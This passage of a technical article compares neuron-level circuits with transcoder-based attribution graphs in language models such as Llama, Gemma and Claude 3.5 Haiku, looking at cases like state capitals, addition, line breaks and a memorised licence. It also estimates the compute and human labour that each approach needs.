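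They used RelP, with zero in place of a partner prompt's activations, to estimate each neuron's contribution to the sum of the model's five highest logits, and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They also removed 12 neurons by hand, because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories in Haiku's graph:

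| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | English only; multilingual; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | English only; multilingual; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None given |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They tested each group by multiplying all its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

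The exception was the "state" group. Steering it may have made "Austin" less likely without making another word the top answer, or the rest of the question may have made the group redundant. Either way, RelP attributed part of the answer to these neurons, but the intervention didn't confirm that they mattered. This is a problem for the neuron account regardless of what one thinks of the transcoder.

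A broader test used 50 questions of the same kind and changed only one neuron, the most important in the "say a capital" group. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that Llama computes the state as an intermediate step, and it doesn't depend on the choice of 23 neurons for one prompt.

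The two accounts share the main step, and interventions on both models support it. The finer details are less certain. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, so the label describes the role the researchers gave that neuron in the circuit better than it describes what the neuron responds to. The 23 neurons are only 9 per cent of those traced, and Arora and colleagues don't report how much of the answer these neurons can produce by themselves. Because the models differ, the neuron circuit can't show whether the CLT left out a step in Haiku.

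Arora and colleagues were less successful with antonyms, another behaviour that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in a Claude model. When they asked Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons that distinguished the languages, and dozens that distinguished the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. But no single neuron represented "opposite" across the prompts the way one had represented "say a capital".

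### Adding two numbers

Haiku's attribution graph for "36+59=" has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a related split in Llama 3.1 8B while studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?".

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could have moved six steps around it. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the result, and swapped only that part of the activation between two prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as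 it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

The swap from months to addition gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never raised the probability of a month. On questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of interventions, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month.

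Feucht and colleagues describe how the model stores a sum $n$ with pairs of numbers called Fourier features:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

Each pair places $n$ on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps. With $T = 10$, the sums 95 and 45 are at the same point because both end in 5, but with $T = 100$ they are on opposite sides. The sums 95 and 92 are 108 degrees apart on the first circle and only 11 degrees apart on the second. So the short periods encode the last digit and the long ones the approximate size, much like the two paths in Haiku. This also fits the answers that were 100 too high, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

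Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. They selected neurons whose output vectors had at least 40 per cent of their length inside the subspace for the result. A random vector would have about 6 per cent there, since the subspace has 16 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096 ($\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$). The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different period.

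Haiku's graph looks different in one respect, in that it has separate features for particular endings, such as sums ending in 5. The two descriptions may still be compatible. The quantity $\cos(2\pi(n-5)/10)$ is 1 for a sum that ends in 5 and 0.81 for one that ends in 4 or 6. A feature that activated only when this quantity exceeded 0.9 would respond only to sums ending in 5, and ten such features could cover the circle. This is one possible explanation of Haiku's features.

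Both forms seem to exist at different depths, at least in Llama. Arora and colleagues ran the Instruct version of the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP scores separated one final digit from the rest. They found at least one good neuron for every digit, and all the strong ones were in layer 19 or later. They found noisier neurons for the tens digit and suggest that these may respond to the approximate size of the sum. Layer 18 may compute positions on the circles and later neurons may pick out digits from them, but nobody has traced that connection, and the two papers used different versions of Llama.

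Reading the automatic descriptions of neurons would not have revealed the digit neurons. The description of the one that best identified sums ending in 1 was about the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues found it because they knew what to look for, so they might have been able to find a neuron for any pattern. To check, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. Only 2 and 5, the factors of 10, gave convincing results, with one neuron each. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed close to chance.

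### Removing the same sum from neurons and features

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the layer-18 analysis of addition with transcoders trained on that layer, which gives the closest match between the two approaches. They selected features by the same 40 per cent rule that had picked out the neurons. Of the three transcoders they tried, a public one with about 131,000 features had the most, with 87. For 63 of them, the decoder closely matched the output vector of a neuron, while the other 24 had weaker matches. Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed each group's contribution from the original model's MLP output and measured its accuracy on addition:

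| Removed at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| 24 other features | No noticeable fall |

Removing the features did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder captured most of what the neurons contribute. Most of the 63 features also responded to the same pairs of numbers as their matching neurons. Here the transcoder mainly repeats the neuron explanation using more units.

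Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the features that match neurons have strong causal effects, and that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. Their figures don't quite support this. Removing all 87 features cut accuracy to 30.6 per cent, but removing only the 63 that match neurons left it at 75.2 per cent. The other 24 had no visible effect alone, but seem to account for a further fall of 45 points once the 63 were gone.

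Accuracy can hide a contribution in this way because an answer stays right as long as it scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, with the 63 features supplying 4 of that lead and the other 24 supplying 2. Removing either group leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. Measuring the logit difference instead of accuracy would show whether the 24 features contribute anything.

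The comparison is also biased towards agreement, because the rule for choosing features used a subspace that Feucht and colleagues had already found. Someone who traced the sum through the transcoder from the beginning might have produced a different account, and would also have had to work out what 28 neurons do from 87 features.

### Line breaks and the word "red"

When text has a fixed line width, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular positions in a line and together help the model predict where the line ends. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same behaviour in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters. For each transcoder feature and each neuron, they plotted average activity against position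 in the line.

Of the eight features in layer 20 with the cleanest peaks, seven had a corresponding neuron that peaked at the same place with a similar width, and in most cases the weights matched too. The eighth had a less distinct peak, and no neuron with a similar curve had matching weights. This suggests that a researcher could have found nearly all the layer's clean position detectors without training a transcoder.

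The match is much weaker outside these eight features. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of them closely matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the test was too loose, which may explain some of the difference. But they also chose the layer and the eight examples that show the clearest agreement.

The causal evidence is weak as well. Ablating neurons in the layers they consider most suitable, 18 to 26, reduced the model's accuracy on line breaks only slightly. The subspace for character position had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, where its structure is less clear. The features and neurons in layer 20 may therefore track the same quantity after the model has mostly finished using it.

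The "red" example supports the opposite conclusion. Three layer-22 neurons are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", but none of them would make a good node labelled "red". One also responds to words such as "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", including "teddy". Ablations and the connections in the attribution graph suggest that the first two together promote the answer.

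A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski had trained themselves contained two features that responded specifically to "red" and only loosely matched any single neuron. The decoder of one was approximately

$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

where each $n$ is the output direction of a neuron. Neuron 5039 is the one for "red" and "transparent", and 7405 is the one for colours. This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Among the contexts that most strongly activated neuron 5039, the two features picked out those about the colour and left out those about transparency.

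Both accounts can be right about this prompt. Later layers receive the sum of what the neurons write, and that sum may point to "red" more clearly than any of its parts. The accounts conflict over whether the model treats the combination as one thing. Ablating the neurons can't settle this, because it would harm the translation either way. A better test would be to look for a later component that responds to the combination but not to the separate neurons.

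Two transcoders for the same layer also gave different results. In the graph from Google's public transcoder, the only relevant features were close copies of the three neurons, and one of them failed to distinguish "red" from "transparent", just as its neuron does. Whether a transcoder separates these neurons' meanings therefore depends on its training, and the evidence that it can do so here comes from one prompt.

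### A memorised software licence

The explanations that conflict most come from two kinds of transcoder. The paper on the two-layer XOR model, in which a CLT skipped a step, also examines how Gemma 2 2B recalls the MIT licence, a short text included with much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence.

The graph from per-layer transcoders shows two groups of features in the late layers. One promotes every form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" and "build". Together they favour "sell". The verb-list features receive input from the verbs earlier in the list, while the "sell" features depend on features for "and/or" and for software licences. There are also direct connections from words specific to this licence,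 which may represent the memorised part. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, with a small correction from memory.

The CLT's graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one for the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active on nearly everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. Read literally, this graph means the model looks up the next word directly from the text of the licence.

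To test whether the verb features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active where expected on 11 of the first set and on none of the second. When the researchers steered two of the features in the opposite direction, the model continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they made up with a similar list of verbs, the same intervention shifted the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

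The invented licence is the most useful evidence here because the model can't have memorised it. It shows that Gemma 2 2B has a general mechanism for controlling verb forms and that the per-layer features affect it. The CLT's graph omits this mechanism. But the experiment doesn't show that the model needs it to recall the real licence. Pushing late activations towards "selling" could change the answer even if the model had originally looked up "sell" from the early tokens. A more decisive experiment would keep the early layers intact, stop the middle layers from passing on information about verb forms, and test whether the model still completed the real licence.

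The researchers accept that the CLT's account of this passage might be correct and that the intermediate steps might be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders. The two sets of transcoders came from different projects, so some of the difference may be due to how well each was trained. One reader objected that the case might show only that this CLT missed a feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, because the training objective encourages such omissions.

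### How researchers chose the cases

These examples can't tell us how often neurons and features agree, because the way people chose them affects the result. Arora and colleagues looked for behaviours that already had a published CLT account, then for neurons that would reproduce it. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose addition because its neuron mechanism was already unusually clean. The licence passage came from researchers who had repeatedly seen the two kinds of transcoder disagree. An attempt that failed to match a published graph would also make a less attractive case study.

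Choosing nodes by their descriptions makes agreement even easier. With 257 neurons to choose from, a person who already has six categories in mind may be able to fill them all. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the same descriptions to people who haven't seen the published graph, or by asking others to fill the categories of a false graph. Among these cases, the search for remainders in addition comes closest to such a control.

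Few of the explanations have a faithfulness score. For addition, removing neurons and removing features at layer 18 give comparable figures, but these measure only how much the model loses, not whether the chosen parts could do the sum alone. Neither account has a faithfulness score for the capitals question, the translation of "red" or the licence. A steering experiment can show that a labelled group matters and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained, as Marks and colleagues' grammatical circuits did with a score of 0.21.

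## Computing cost and human labour

An in-model circuit requires no computing until someone asks a question, because its nodes are already part of the model. A surrogate requires most of its computing up front, for training. Researchers hope to make up for this with graphs that are quicker to read.

### Before the first question

In an appendix to *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train CLTs for two of Google's open models on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, running at half its theoretical speed.

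| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

Most of this cost comes from the decoder vectors. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a CLT feature writes to about 13 layers on average and needs a separate decoder vector for each, plus one encoder vector. Each vector is 2,304 numbers long, so the number of parameters is about

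$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 14 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{10}$$

The CLT has about 25 times as many parameters as the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations for a billion tokens, close to the published estimate. At two bytes per parameter, the CLT would fill 129 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100.

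Per-layer transcoders would need only a seventh as many parameters as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with the same number of features, because each of their features has only one decoder vector. But they need more features to perform as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, used their open-source library to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers and 300 million training tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. By the calculation above, this CLT has about 19 billion parameters and its training needed about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That would take 20 GPU-hours at the speed that Ameisen and colleagues assume, so the actual run used about seven times as many GPU-hours. The comparison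 is rough, but it suggests that an academic group should expect to need more GPU-hours than the table lists.

Training also requires the model's activations at every layer for every token. Saving them to disk is faster than recomputing them if training reads them several times, but Draye and colleagues put the files at about 20 terabytes for the Llama run. They report that 8-bit storage and compression reduced this to around 4 terabytes, although the compression factor they give, at most 3.6, would only reduce it to about 5.6. The 8-bit version also introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5 per cent, so a CLT trained on these files learns from inexact activations.

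SAEs, by contrast, take a lot of computing because a large model can need many of them and they are large themselves. Marks and colleagues' method uses three in every layer. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted online, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers would need 240, and the SAEs usually have more parameters than the model. Its own method uses only four SAEs, about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and trains a mask to select the features. One of the resulting circuits recovered 95 per cent of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes.

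The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. When Gemma looked up a name in a Python dictionary, it relied on features that detect repeated tokens, so they asked for a name that appeared in the dictionary as a value but not as a key. Python would return an error, but the model gave the start of the error message a probability of 8 per cent and "1" a probability of 66 per cent. The method that needs fewer resources found something true about the full model, but it can show only that information is present at one of the four chosen depths, not where or how the model computes it.

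An SAE trained with little compute can also look better than it is. If a circuit may include error nodes, a badly trained SAE leaves more information in them, so the circuit needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness score.

Learned features take more computing to train again when the model changes, which Arora and colleagues consider a drawback for following a model through its training. At 210 GPU-hours each, new CLTs for 20 successive versions of Gemma 2 2B would take 4,200 GPU-hours. Reusing the old CLT avoids this extra training, but in Friedman and Song's experiments its graphs became less reliable on exactly the facts that had changed.

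Many researchers avoid these costs by using published collections of sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Each collection can serve many users, but it covers only the models and versions its developers chose.

### The cost of each question

ACDC runs the model about once for every edge it tests, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Gradient methods score everything in a few passes:

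| Method | What it scores | Passes for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | About 32,000 forward |
| EAP | Edges | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five steps | Edges | About five times as many as EAP |
| Integrated gradients with ten steps | Nodes | 10 backward |
| RelP | Nodes | 1 backward |

ACDC needs more computing on a larger model because there are more edges and each pass takes longer. By the same count, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have about 1.6 million edges, 49 times as many as GPT-2 small. If it had 8 billion parameters, each pass would also need about 65 times as much computing, so ACDC would need roughly 3,000 times as much in total. EAP would need only about 65 times as much. However, gradient methods such as EAP need more memory, because they have to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

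Scoring edges between single neurons takes more computation. One backward pass from a neuron gives the strength of all its incoming edges, so a graph of 1,000 neurons needs up to 1,000 passes to score half a million possible edges. Arora and colleagues' first program ran these passes one at a time.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of the same group's program, which computes many gradients together, processes several prompts at once and can split a large model across GPUs. It traced neuron circuits for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four H100s, an average of 8.6 GPU-seconds per problem. These prompts are short, and longer texts would take more time.

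Tracing through transcoders requires similar backward passes, one from each target feature. The transcoders also have to fit in memory alongside the model, so using them as a surrogate doesn't obviously save computing at this stage.

### Reading the graph

The human work takes far longer than the computing. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which takes the figure from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even after pruning, a transcoder graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Neuron circuits can take just as long to read. Arora and colleagues were left with 257 neurons for the question about Dallas alone.

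Careful readers also mislabel features. Addition is a useful check because researchers can test a feature on every pair of small numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many errors in the labels they had written from text examples. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusal, which have no complete test.

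ADAG automatically groups and labels neurons. It describes each neuron by how much each earlier token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. The usual method is to examine the text around a neuron's strongest activations, but beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens often don't fully explain why a neuron is active.

To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG compares their inputs and their effects separately, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities:

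$$S = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

If two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens ($s_{\text{in}} = 0.9$) but have very different effects ($s_{\text{out}} = 0.1$), the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero, which helps keep neurons with opposite effects in separate groups. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, but a person chooses the number of groups.

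One language model writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the predictions for inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real values when based on the automatic descriptions, and 0.78 when based on a human expert's. For effects on the output, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because 20 were written for each group and only the best-scoring one was kept. For output effects, the model that wrote the automatic descriptions also made the predictions.

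Arora and colleagues also tried ADAG on a prompt for which nobody had drawn a circuit by hand. In the prompt, an impatient user with five leftover pills asks Llama what to take. Llama normally gave dangerous advice in 28 per cent of replies. This rose to 88 per cent when the researchers silenced a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", although about a fifth of those replies were incoherent. Silencing another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful replies completely. But the researchers think this group handles instruction-following in general, so its label describes the prompts better than it describes what the neurons do.

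Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model reads short descriptions of a graph's features and sorts the features into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. Given a group's description, a language model could pick the group's member out of ten features 83 per cent of the time for automatic groups of roughly similar size and 67 per cent of the time for human ones.

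Such scores don't show that the groups explain anything. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 automatic groups had names that referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most were named after digits or symbols in the prompt. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87 per cent on the same test. Patel and colleagues conclude that the test measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism. The method did much better on 100 questions about capitals, where it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97.

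*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a third approach, which runs related prompts through the model and uses fixed rules to group features by when they are active. It then tests the groups by swapping their features and compares the effect with swapping random features from the same layers. Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with random ones, which scored only 22 per cent on their test. But that test measures coherence and doesn't show whether a group affects the model's output.

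Automation is most useful for deciding what to read. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand. They had a language model rate how interesting the graphs were, read only the top ten, and considered two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water.

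They also tried the same method on neurons. For the capitals questions, it placed 60 per cent of transcoder features in groups but only 22 per cent of neurons. They had to start with about 150 neurons to get about 30 grouped nodes per graph, compared with 45 features. On a question about Burlington, the neuron graph had no group for Vermont. This is some evidence that features are quicker to read. However, the descriptions came from the strongest activations, an approach that may suit neurons less well than ADAG's method.

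### When a surrogate pays for itself

If training takes $G$ GPU-hours at a price $p$, and the surrogate saves an amount $s$ on each question, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{G\,p}{s}$$

questions. Take the CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with its 3,844 GPU-hours, and assume that a GPU-hour costs 3 dollars and a researcher's hour 100 dollars. These prices are only illustrative. Training then costs 11,532 dollars, and the answer depends almost entirely on what the surrogate saves:

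| Saving on each question | Value | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of a researcher's reading | 100 dollars | 116 |
| The whole cost of automatic annotation | 60 cents | 19,220 |
| The whole cost of tracing neurons | 0.7 cents | About 1.6 million |

The last row uses ADAG's 8.6 GPU-seconds, measured on a model of similar size. It favours the surrogate by assuming that tracing through it would take no computing. A surrogate therefore can't realistically save as much computing as it takes to train. To be worthwhile, it has to save people's time, and nobody seems to have measured how much longer a person takes to read a neuron graph than a feature graph of the same behaviour.

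If the saving is an hour per question, a research group that studies one model closely could recover the cost within a year or so. Recovering it would take only seven questions for Gemma 2 2B, but 808 for the 9B model if training were seven times less efficient, as in the Llama run. Two weeks of an engineer's time at the researcher's rate would add 80 questions to any of these totals, and the count would start again each time the surrogate was retrained. With a published surrogate, $G$ is zero for the user, so any saving is a net gain from the first question.

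The calculation also assumes that both graphs are equally trustworthy. Users of a surrogate still have to check that the steps in its graph occur in the original model. If that takes an hour longer than checking a neuron circuit, the saving disappears and never offsets the resources used to build the surrogate, however many questions people ask.
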